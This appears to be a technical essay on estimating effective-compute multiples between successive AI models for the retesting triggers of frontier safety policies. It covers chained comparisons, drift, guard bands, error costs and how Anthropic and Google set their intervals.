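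Some errors don't grow with the number of links. If the fitting code uses an exponent of 0.11 instead of the true 0.10, each link of 1.3 comes out as 1.27 and the chain as 3.3. A single comparison across the whole gap would also give 3.3, because this error is proportional to the logarithm of the gain. Errors that recur at full size in every link, however small the step, are more of a concern because they grow with the number of links.

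An error in measuring a middle model can also cancel. If the laboratory overestimates the second model by 10%, the first link is too high and the second is too low by the same factor. The errors cancel only if the laboratory uses the same measurement, on the same curve, in both links. Training the middle recipe's ladder again for the second link introduces a new error.

### Why laboratories repeat the same errors

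A laboratory tends to reuse its method from one generation to the next, which makes the links in the chain comparable but repeats the method's faults in each one. For example, if developers improve the coding data each generation but the test text is mostly ordinary prose, every link misses part of the gain.

Fitting code that stops too early or assumes the wrong floor also repeats that error in every link, and resampling intervals don't reveal it. Likewise, if staff always tune the new recipe more carefully than the old one, the estimated multiple is too high in every link.

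Reusing the same ladder sizes matters if gains grow with compute. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, reports that many past improvements in pretraining reduced loss by more at larger scales. Suppose each new recipe raises the scaling exponent by 2.4%, for example from 0.100 to 0.1024. The gain then grows by 18% between a ladder that stops at 10^22 FLOP and a full-size model at 10^25. A laboratory that assumes a constant gain underestimates each link in the chain by 15%. The difference in exponents is far too small for an ordinary ladder to detect.

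Small changes add a further bias if the laboratory records "no significant difference" as a multiple of exactly 1. Twenty gains of 3% each multiply to 1.8, although each may be too small to distinguish from noise. The laboratory should record the measured value and its error instead.

### Why a chain can be wrong without any noise

A chain can disagree with the direct comparison even when every measurement is perfect, partly because the laboratory measures each link at a different scale. Suppose the successor's recipe has an exponent of 0.105 and K is 6.1, and a third model uses the same recipe with ten times the successor's compute. Its multiple over the successor is 10, so the chain gives 61. On the assessed model's curve, however, the third model's loss corresponds to a multiple of 68, because the newer recipe's advantage has grown by another 12%.

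The curves themselves are consistent. To make the chain exact, the laboratory has to convert the third model's compute into the assessed model's recipe at the third model's loss, instead of reusing the gain it measured at the successor's loss. This means recalculating the old links whenever a new model extends the range.

Changing the tests has a larger effect. Suppose the first update triples effective compute on code and leaves science unchanged, and the second triples it on science and leaves code unchanged. The newest model then has three times the oldest model's effective compute on both subjects, so the direct K is 3 for any weighting of the two subjects.

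| Weight on the subject that improved | First link | Second link | Chain | Direct K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 75% | 2.28 | 2.28 | 5.2 | 3 |

A laboratory could easily end up in the last row by choosing tests that suit each release, such as coding tests for a coding update. It could end up in the first row by dropping benchmarks as soon as models do well on them. Keeping one set of weights for the whole chain removes the discrepancy.

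### Dependence on the reference recipe

The choice of reference can determine whether recipes seem to improve at all. Gundlach and colleagues used their fitted curves to construct an example series of mixture-of-experts transformers in which only the training compute grows from year to year. The recipe multiplier rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, the older design, but stays at 2 when measured against dense transformers.

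Both results hold for the same models because a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate the researchers cite for notable models, the fitted exponents of 0.093 and 0.067 imply that the multiplier grows each year by a factor of 4.1^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 1.7. Rapid progress against a fixed old algorithm therefore does not guarantee any improvement over current ones.

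The same effect changes K in a retesting rule. Suppose a laboratory trains two transformers with the same recipe, using three times the compute for the second. K is 3 on the transformer's own curve and 3^(0.093/0.067), or 4.6, on the LSTM's curve. After five such steps, the cumulative multiples are 243 and about 2,000. No laboratory would use an LSTM as its reference today, but any frozen recipe with a flatter curve than the assessed model's will also make K too high. One with a steeper curve will make K too low, which is the more dangerous error.

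### Small steps below the trigger

Suppose a laboratory releases two models in a row, each with three times the effective compute of the one before. Neither step reaches a fourfold trigger for full testing, but together they increase effective compute ninefold. If the laboratory compares each model only with its predecessor, it can keep releasing models this way without ever running the full tests.

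The multiple therefore has to be measured from the last fully assessed model. Anthropic committed to this in version 2.2 of its policy, which made "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment" the baseline. With that baseline, the first model can skip the assessment because its K is 3, but the second needs one because its K is 9.

This rule still allows a large jump between assessments. The gap can reach just under 4 times the size of the last step, so with threefold steps the limit is nearly 12. A laboratory can anticipate such a jump, because after a model with a K of 3, only a factor of 1.33 remains before the trigger. It can plan the next assessment before the next run starts, or assess the current model early so that the following one is only three times ahead of its baseline.

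Two ordinary updates, each below the trigger of 4, can pass it together. On the capability index of Ho and colleagues, the gap between Claude 3 Opus and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is roughly sixfold, made up of two steps of about 2.3 and 2.6.

In August 2025, Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4.1, a small step from Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the new model met neither the fourfold criterion nor the six-month one, so the policy required no new evaluations. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway to track progress. Such tests cover only part of what the policy required of a comprehensive assessment, so they shouldn't change the baseline. A later update would still have had to be compared with Opus 4.

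In 2026 Anthropic has also compared new models with its strongest ones, regardless of which models the new ones directly replaced. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond Claude Mythos Preview. Although Opus 5 was the upgrade to Opus 4.8, Anthropic compared it with Claude Fable 5 and judged Opus 5 no more capable overall. Like the comparison of Claude Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5, these comparisons are direct and don't need to be chained across generations.

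Small increases can add up when each new model is judged "no more capable" than the last. If five successive models each exceed their predecessor by 10% and still count as equal, the fifth will be at 1.6 times the original model's level. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, limits this. It lets developers do less testing on a model that is similarly safe to a "safe reference model", but the reference must itself have completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. A model that received reduced testing therefore shouldn't be able to serve as the next reference.

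Models that were on the market before the chapter's publication are an exception and can serve as references without that assessment. If a reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable one or complete the testing it skipped. An AI laboratory could adopt the same provision for K. If it discovers a serious flaw in an old assessment, every model that skipped the tests because of that assessment needs a new baseline.

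### What price statisticians do about drift

Statistical offices have a similar problem with consumer price indexes. They can compare each month with a fixed base month, or they can chain the index by multiplying together the month-to-month changes. Diewert (2021), in *The Chain Drift Problem and Multilateral Indexes*, explains that chaining is attractive because neighbouring months have far more products in common than distant ones. In many economies, 2% or 3% of price quotes disappear every month as products come and go, so about a quarter of the original products have no match after a year.

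Chained price indexes can give wrong results when prices fall and then recover. In Diewert's example, a shop sells two products, each at a price of 1. One goes on sale at half price, and purchases jump from 10 units to 5,000. When the price returns to 1, shoppers have stocked up and buy only one unit, and a period later they buy 10 again. Prices and purchases are then back where they started, but a chained Laspeyres index, which weights price changes by the earlier period's purchases, shows a rise of 87%. A chained Fisher index, which uses both periods' purchases and which an official manual had recommended, shows a fall of 2%.

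How often links are made also matters. In *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes*, Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2011) studied 19 categories of supermarket goods. How they grouped the data over time changed chained-index estimates by 0.28% to 29.73%, even with a recommended type of formula. Indexes built from monthly data, and sometimes quarterly data, still drifted.

Diewert notes that chaining works well when trends are smooth. AI capabilities mostly rise rather than fluctuate, which is a fair argument for using chains in AI. But the laboratory's emphasis does fluctuate, as when it tests one release mainly on code and the next on science.

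One remedy is a check that the economist Correa Walsh proposed in 1901. The statistician adds a last period identical to the first, so the product of all the links should be 1. A laboratory can do the same by adding a link from the newest model back to the assessed one. If five links multiply to 3.7 and the direct comparison gives 5.5, the product around the loop is 3.7 / 5.5, or 0.67 instead of 1. Spread evenly, that is a shortfall of about 8% per link. The check can't show which links are wrong, and it misses any error that affects the chain and the direct comparison equally.

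Statisticians can also compare many periods at once with a multilateral index. One version calculates the index with each period in turn as the base and takes the geometric mean of the results. Diewert and Shimizu (2025) report in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* that such methods largely eliminate chain drift. The methods can still work poorly when too few products match across periods, and adding a new period changes the results for old ones.

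A capability index works similarly. Ho and colleagues fit all models and benchmarks together, so within one fit the gap between the oldest and newest models equals the sum of the gaps between neighbours. But a new fit changes the old scores. Statistical offices handle the same problem in price indexes by calculating the index over a moving window of periods and splicing each window onto the last. Diewert considers it safest to average the link over all the periods two windows share.

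A laboratory can splice two versions of its index in the same way. Two of Anthropic's scores dropped by about 1.5 points between July and September 2026, so one could subtract that much from any other July score before comparing it with a September one. More shared models would make the correction more reliable, but a single fit is still better.

A retesting rule compares the new model with the assessed model specifically, because the evidence about dangerous capabilities is about the assessed model. Averaging over bases therefore suits the rule less well than it suits price indexes, where no base month matters more than another. If the assessed model's curve gives a multiple of 3.7 and an older curve gives 4.6, their geometric mean of 4.1 isn't the multiple that the rule is based on. The older curve is better used as a check on the 3.7.

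### Comparing the remedies

In a direct comparison, the laboratory skips the intermediate models and looks up the newest model's loss on the assessed model's curve. This takes almost no compute if the laboratory has kept the old ladder's losses. It should also keep the weights of every model in the ladder so that it can score them on new tests.

Overlapping links are a compromise in which the laboratory compares each model with the previous two instead of one, then finds the set of multiples that best fits all the comparisons. By the fifth generation after the baseline, this requires nine comparisons instead of five. The table shows the error in K if every comparison, long or short, has the same error as before.

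| Method | Comparisons | Independent errors | Fully shared errors | True K / recorded K if each comparison is 15% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1.65 | 3.05 | 2.25 |
| Overlapping links | 9 | 1.30 | 2.03 | 1.68 |
| Direct comparison | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.18 |

The table makes the direct comparison look more accurate than it usually is, because a longer gap usually means more extrapolation and a larger error. But if the errors in the links are independent, the direct comparison is still more accurate than the chain as long as its error is below a factor of 1.65, which is considerably larger than the error in a single link.

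Overlaps also help detect bias. If every comparison is 15% too low, two neighbouring links multiply to a value 28% too low, while the comparison that spans both is only 15% too low. Dividing the product by the spanning comparison gives 0.85, the bias of one comparison. After five generations, four such ratios are available. They are noisy, but together they can show that the links are consistently too low.

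A frozen reference ladder helps the laboratory detect changes in its software or test. The laboratory keeps one recipe unchanged and trains its ladder again in every generation, with the current software and chips. With the budgets used earlier, this takes 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.06% of the successor's training compute. Since the recipe hasn't changed, its multiple over its earlier self should be 1. If its reducible loss is 1% lower than last time and the exponent is 0.10, the apparent multiple is 1.1. This difference could come from a change in the software or test, or from random noise, so the laboratory should repeat a few runs before correcting anything.

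It is best to freeze the assessed model's own recipe, because K then keeps its meaning. A laboratory that freezes a recipe for many years gets a consistent record, but its figures depend more and more on an outdated curve. It can replace the frozen recipe at a full assessment and run the old and new references side by side for one generation to link the two records.

Resetting K to 1 at each full assessment does the most to limit drift. Past errors in K no longer affect the next decision, because the laboratory has examined the new baseline directly. Anthropic's six-month limit also reduced drift, by preventing a chain from growing for years.

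A reset doesn't protect against errors within the current chain. If each recorded link is 1.3, K passes the trigger of 4 at the sixth update, when it reaches 4.8. But if each link is 15% too low, the true K is almost 13 by then and passed the trigger at the fourth update. It is therefore sensible to use the chain for early planning and make a direct comparison before any decision to skip the tests. If the two disagree, the direct result should count as the official K unless the old curve has become unusable.

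### When the old curve never reaches the new loss

A direct comparison fails if the old recipe's loss levels off above the new model's loss, because K then has no finite value. This is most likely to happen on subjects that the old training data barely covered.

K becomes implausibly large well before it becomes undefined. Suppose the old recipe's loss on code levels off at 0.300 bits per byte, the assessed model's loss is 0.350, and the exponent is 0.10.

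| New model's loss on code (bits per byte) | K on the old curve |
|---|---|
| 0.3435 | 4 |
| 0.330 | 165 |
| 0.310 | about 10 million |
| 0.299 | None |

K passes the retesting trigger of 4 long before a model's loss reaches the floor of the old curve. If the new model's loss is below that floor, so that K has no value, the laboratory should count K as above the trigger and run the tests. It should also rule out leaked test text and a mismatch in how it measured the two losses, because either could push the new model's loss below the floor.

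A chain can still give a finite number when the direct K doesn't exist, because each newer recipe may have a lower floor than the one before. That number can describe how far the models have moved step by step, but it isn't an estimate of the direct K.

Benchmarks have a similar limit, since scores near 0% or 100% are poor measures of ability. If no test can measure both the assessed model and the newest one, the laboratory has to connect them through intermediate models that score in the middle range on both easier and harder tests. It should do this while the older models can still be run, because missing comparisons are hard to replace later.

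## Deciding when the estimate is uncertain

In the running example, the estimate of K is 3.7 and the trigger is 4, so a laboratory that uses only the point estimate can skip the full assessment even though the true K may be above 4. Suppose that refitting the scaling curves to resampled runs gives a standard deviation of 0.25 in the natural logarithm of K. The 90% interval for K is then about 2.5 to 5.6.

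The logarithm of 3.7 is 1.308 and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The gap of 0.078 is only 0.31 standard deviations, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, there is a 38% chance that the true K is at least 4. The one-sided 95% upper bound, which the true K has a 5% chance of exceeding, is

3.7 × e^(1.645 × 0.25) ≈ 5.6.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did not state a confidence level for its fourfold criterion, so it did not settle what to do with an estimate like this.

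### Guard bands

Inspectors have the same problem when a measurement is close to a legal or technical limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), reproduces JCGM 106, the international guide to such decisions. An overview by the JCGM (2023), a joint committee of eight measurement bodies, still lists JCGM 106 as the part of its guidance on conformity decisions.

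The guide distinguishes a tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from an acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. For a retesting rule, the tolerance limit is a true K of 4, and the acceptance limit is the highest estimated K at which the laboratory may skip the assessment. The gap between the two limits is called the guard band.

A laboratory that acts on the central estimate has no guard band. OIML calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk, and notes that the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50% when the measured value is at the limit. Inspectors who use this rule therefore usually limit the measurement error too. In one example from legal metrology, two standard deviations may be at most a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed. By loose analogy, two standard deviations of ln K should be at most a third of ln 4, which is 0.46. In the running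 example they are 0.50, so the estimate is slightly too uncertain for simple acceptance.

A more cautious laboratory skips the assessment only if the upper bound is below 4, which requires an estimate below 4 / e^(1.645 × 0.25), or about 2.65. The range from 2.65 to 4 is the guard band, and an estimate of 3.7 is well inside it. The engineering standard ISO 14253-1 uses a guard band of two standard deviations by default, which limits the chance of wrongly accepting an item to 2.3%. With that band, the laboratory would assess any model with an estimate above 2.4.

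Police put the guard band on the other side of the limit. In one of the guide's examples, a radar measures speed with a standard error of 2%, and officers want to be 99.9% sure before they fine a driver. Where the limit is 100 km/h, they issue tickets only at about 107 km/h or more. A laboratory that applied the same rule at 95% confidence would order an assessment only for estimates above 6. That burden of proof suits a punishment, but a laboratory needs strong evidence to skip a safety test, rather than to run one.

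### Weighing the two mistakes

The 95% cut-off is arbitrary. OIML treats the acceptance limit as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of the two possible mistakes. In a retesting rule, the consequences of each mistake determine the cut-off.

Let A be the cost of a full assessment, including any delay to the model, and let H be the average harm that the assessment would prevent if K is at least 4. Let p be the chance that K is at least 4, and assume for now that skipping is harmless below that. Assessing costs A whatever K turns out to be, while skipping costs p × H on average. The laboratory should therefore assess when

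p > A / H.

An unneeded assessment wastes A. A missed one costs H − A, because the laboratory at least saved the cost of the tests. If a missed assessment is R times as bad as an unneeded one, H is (R + 1) × A, and the cut-off becomes

p > 1 / (1 + R).

| Cost of a missed assessment relative to an unneeded one (R) | Assess if the chance that K ≥ 4 is above | Assess at any estimate above |
|---|---|---|
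| 1 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 3.4 |
| 9 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 19 | 5% | 2.65 |
| 99 | 1% | 2.2 |

Acting on the central estimate is right only if a missed assessment is exactly as bad as an unneeded one, and acting on the 95% upper bound implies that it is 19 times as bad. In the running example, where p is 38%, the laboratory should assess the model unless this ratio, R, is less than about 1.6, so it doesn't need a precise figure for R.

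For lower estimates, it does need at least a rough one. Suppose that one in 50 models with a K of 4 or more has a dangerous ability that the assessment would catch, and that missing it does damage equal to the cost of 500 assessments. Then H is 10 times A and the cut-off is 10%. If the damage is 5,000 times the cost of an assessment, the cut-off is 1%. Nobody has good figures for either quantity, but colleagues can challenge written estimates more easily than an unexplained 95%.

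The rules also differ in how many assessments they require. Suppose that the true multiples of a laboratory's new models have a median of 3, with about two thirds of them between 1.8 and 4.9. Of 1,000 such models, about 280 have a K of at least 4. With the same measurement error as before, the rules would give roughly these results:

| Rule | Models assessed | Assessments missed | Unneeded assessments |
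|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate (above 4) | 300 | 54 | 74 |
| Cost ratio of 9 (above 2.9) | 520 | 7 | 250 |
| Upper bound (above 2.65) | 590 | 3 | 310 |
| Assess every model | 1,000 | 0 | 720 |

If a missed assessment is 9 times as bad as an unneeded one, the central estimate does much worse than either of the next two rules. Those two rules lead to similar total harm in this case, so being somewhat too cautious does little extra harm. If the two errors are equally bad, the central estimate is clearly the best of the four rules.

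A laboratory's past record can also change p itself. The 38% comes from the measurement alone, as if every value of ln K had been equally likely beforehand. OIML gives a formula for adding earlier knowledge, in which each source counts in proportion to one over its squared standard deviation. If past models had a median K of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in ln K, the combined estimate is

(16 × 1.308 + 4 × 1.099) / 20 = 1.266,

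or a K of about 3.5, and the chance that it is at least 4 falls to 30%. If the median had been 6, the chance would rise to 53%. The past multiples need to come from reliable measurements, though, because a method that always reads low would produce a falsely reassuring record.

### Anthropic's fourfold interval and sixfold buffer

A model with a K of 4.1 is hardly more dangerous than one with a K of 3.9. How close the model could be to a dangerous level of ability matters more, and Anthropic (2023) included a safety margin for this in the first version of its policy. Its warning tests were meant to trigger while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, and the company would repeat them at every fourfold increase.

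In the worst case, the previously assessed model was just too weak to set off the warning tests. In units of that model's effective compute, the dangerous level is 6 and the next tests are due at 4. A model tested on time is still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level, so the laboratory can understate K by up to that factor without the model passing that level before it is tested. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a model recorded at exactly 4 has a 5% chance of actually exceeding 6.

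The buffer therefore gives about the same protection as a 95% guard band, but it sits above the trigger instead of below it. The running example's successor, recorded at 3.7, has a 38% chance of exceeding the trigger but only about a 3% chance of exceeding 6. If the laboratory also acts on the upper bound, it can skip the assessment only when the estimate is 2.65 or lower, and a model recorded at 2.65 has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of exceeding 6. A laboratory with a reliable buffer may reasonably decide that it doesn't need both margins.

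It is less clear how reliable the buffer would have been. Anthropic made it larger than the interval so that training could continue during the tests, and that training uses up some of the buffer. If effective compute grows by 20% before the results arrive, the remaining factor is 1.25, and the 5% chance becomes 19%. The buffer's size was also a design aim, so the true distance between the warning tests and the dangerous level may differ from it. If that distance has its own standard deviation of 0.3 in the logarithm, the chance is 15% even without further training.

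Anthropic planned for errors in both directions. If a warning test fired and closer analysis showed the buffer was larger than sixfold, staff would write new tests before training resumed. If a model had already passed the dangerous level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and decide whether to delete them. It would then revise the policy, for example by testing more often.

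Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* left no such room between the interval and the buffer. Google aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute. It also wanted warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a factor of six of the critical level. If models first pass those tests exactly at that distance, then in the worst case a model recorded at 6 has a 50% chance of already being past the critical level. Only tests that models pass earlier would protect against an understated K. To match Anthropic's 5%, Google would have needed a ninefold buffer or tests at about every fourfold increase.

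### Errors that refitting leaves out

All these probabilities depend on the standard deviation of 0.25, which reflects only random variation between runs. The guide assumes that the measurer has already corrected every significant systematic error they recognise, and that the quantity has essentially one true value. An effective-compute multiple can fail both conditions, because a laboratory may not know about a bias in its ladders and K can differ between code and science.

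For example, if the new recipe's scaling exponent is 0.105 instead of 0.100, K at full size is 6.1, which is above the 95% upper bound of 5.6. The chance of a K that high is about 2% according to the refitted curves, but an ordinary ladder could easily miss such a small difference in exponents. If the laboratory refits its curves with the exponents fixed as equal, no number of resamples will reveal the difference.

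One remedy is to weight each plausible fit. For example, the laboratory might give 70% weight to the fit with equal exponents and 15% each to the fits with K = 6.1 and K = 2.3, assuming the same random error around each estimate.

| | Equal exponents only | Weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that K is at least 4 | 38% | 41% |
| Chance that K is above 6 | 3% | 10% |
| 95% upper bound | 5.6 | 6.9 |

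Accounting for model error hardly changes the chance of reaching the trigger, because one alternative fit gives an estimate above it and the other gives one below. But it more than triples the chance that the multiple exceeds 6, which would use up Anthropic's whole buffer. Model error therefore matters most to a laboratory that relies on its buffer to justify acting on the central estimate.

The weights are a matter of judgement, so staff who want to avoid an assessment could choose convenient ones. A simpler rule is to calculate K with every reasonable fit and every risk-relevant measure, then compare the highest credible result with the trigger. In the running example, that result is 6.1, so the laboratory assesses the model.

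An estimate should have to meet set criteria to count as credible, or one bad curve will decide every case. The earlier fit with a wrong floor of 1.80 gave a K of 10, but it also missed the baseline's loss by 0.03, which is enough reason to reject it. The multiple of 26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet can be rejected too, because it came from a benchmark on which the two reference models scored within four points of each other. A laboratory can write down its criteria before it measures the successor. It could require a fitted curve to match the ladder to within the noise and predict the baseline's loss, and require a benchmark to include several old models with well-separated scores. A high estimate that passes these checks should count as credible even if nobody can explain it.

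A laboratory with a long enough record can estimate model error from its past misses. Whenever it makes a better measurement of an old K, such as a direct comparison that replaces a chain, it records how far off the first estimate was. If the misses suggest a further standard deviation of 0.3, independent of the random error, the total is √(0.25² + 0.3²), or 0.39. The upper bound in the running example then rises to 7.0. This method captures errors that nobody has identified, but only if the better measurement doesn't share them.

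### Assessing by default

Sometimes no estimate is credible, because the old curve levels off above the successor's loss, the laboratory has lost the old ladder, or the multiples from loss and from benchmarks differ widely for no known reason. The laboratory should then run the full assessment.

Weighing the two errors supports this default. Without a usable measurement, the best available value of p is the share of comparable past models that had a K of at least 4. That share was 28% in the invented population above, so assessing is the better choice whenever a missed assessment is more than about 2.5 times as bad as an unneeded one. The default also removes an incentive to measure badly, because a laboratory could avoid assessments that way if an unknown K counted as below the trigger.

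Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar default at a later stage, the full assessment. If that assessment could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a dangerous threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed that threshold. The company acknowledged that it might have to do this for a substantial period while its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 with its stricter safeguards as a precaution.

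The policy had no matching default for an uncertain K and relied on the Responsible Scaling Officer's discretion. The officer could order an assessment that the criteria didn't require, but had no power under the policy to waive one that either criterion required. An officer with an estimate of 3.7 and an upper bound of 5.6 could have ordered an assessment, but the policy didn't identify such a bound as a reason to do so.

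The officer could also shorten the next interval for a model just below a threshold. Anthropic gave no formula for this, but a laboratory could derive one from the 2023 design by dividing the estimated distance to the dangerous level by 1.5, which keeps the same margin. A model that seems to be a factor of 3 away would get an interval of a factor of 2.

Some defaults don't depend on K. One was the six-month limit, whose wording was disputed. A critic quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, and wanted it to commit to an assessment at least every six months. A reply argued that the policy already contained that commitment. The difference matters only if staff can check late, which a fixed date would prevent.

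The way a developer uses a model can also be a trigger. Under the policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic must cover in its regular risk reports any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if it estimates that the model's capabilities are low. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers should account for gaps and limitations in their evaluations when they set a safety margin under the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

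### The case against heavy caution

Full assessments take a lot of work. Anthropic warned in 2023 that serious evaluations could be very time-consuming because they would probably require fine-tuning the model. Staff who repeat the tests on a barely changed model have less time to improve the tests. The target in version 2.2 is about a month per assessment, so a laboratory that releases a model every two months could spend half the year on assessments.

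A wide enough interval also makes the estimate pointless. The table shows the point at which the 95% upper bound reaches the trigger.

| Standard deviation of ln K | Assess at any estimate above |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.65 |
| 0.39 | 2.1 |
| 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 0.84 | 1.0 |

At 0.50, doubling the training compute is enough to require an assessment even if the recipe hasn't changed. At 0.84, even a model that appears no better than the baseline would need one. A chain of five comparisons with partly shared errors can reach 0.84. If every model will be assessed anyway, the laboratory could skip the ladders, though it would lose a useful tool for planning when the next assessment is due.

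The upper-bound rule also gives a laboratory an incentive to report a narrow interval to avoid assessments, and the easiest way to narrow the interval is to leave out model error. The policy should therefore specify how to calculate the interval, including which alternative fits to try. Acting on the central estimate avoids this incentive, but it doesn't reward the laboratory for measuring K more precisely.

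Better measurement reduces both kinds of mistake, and OIML recommends weighing its cost against the savings. In the running example, adding one larger run of each recipe and the finished baseline to the ladders cuts the random error by about a third, from a standard deviation of 0.25 to about 0.17. That raises the cut-off for assessment from 2.65 to about 3.0, so a model estimated at 2.9 could skip the tests. The extra runs use about 1% of the successor's training compute. For a model estimated at 3.7, they would probably be wasted, because the standard deviation would have to fall below 0.05 to bring the upper bound under 4. The laboratory should spend the effort on the assessment instead.

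Staged testing is often better than either running a full assessment or skipping it. The 2023 policy allowed for staging within the assessment itself, for example by starting with a simple multiple-choice test and moving to harder ones only if the model did well. A laboratory could do the same for estimates inside the guard band. Suppose a quick set of automated tests costs 5% of a full assessment, catches 90% of the dangerous models and sends 20% of the harmless ones on to the full tests. In the running example, with H at 10 times A, skipping the assessment has an expected loss of 3.8A, and a full assessment costs A. With staged testing, the quick tests cost 0.05A, the follow-up assessments cost about 0.2A and missed dangers add an expected loss of 0.38A, for a total of about 0.63A. Once H is more than about 20 times A, staged testing is no longer better than a full assessment, because the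 expected loss from the 10% of dangerous models that the quick tests miss is too large.

Anthropic has since used test results to judge how far a model has advanced. It compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos Preview using evaluations covering biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. Where tests are practical to run on every release, evaluators no longer need to rely on an uncertain K to decide whether to run them. K can still help them decide how much expert time to spend on a model.
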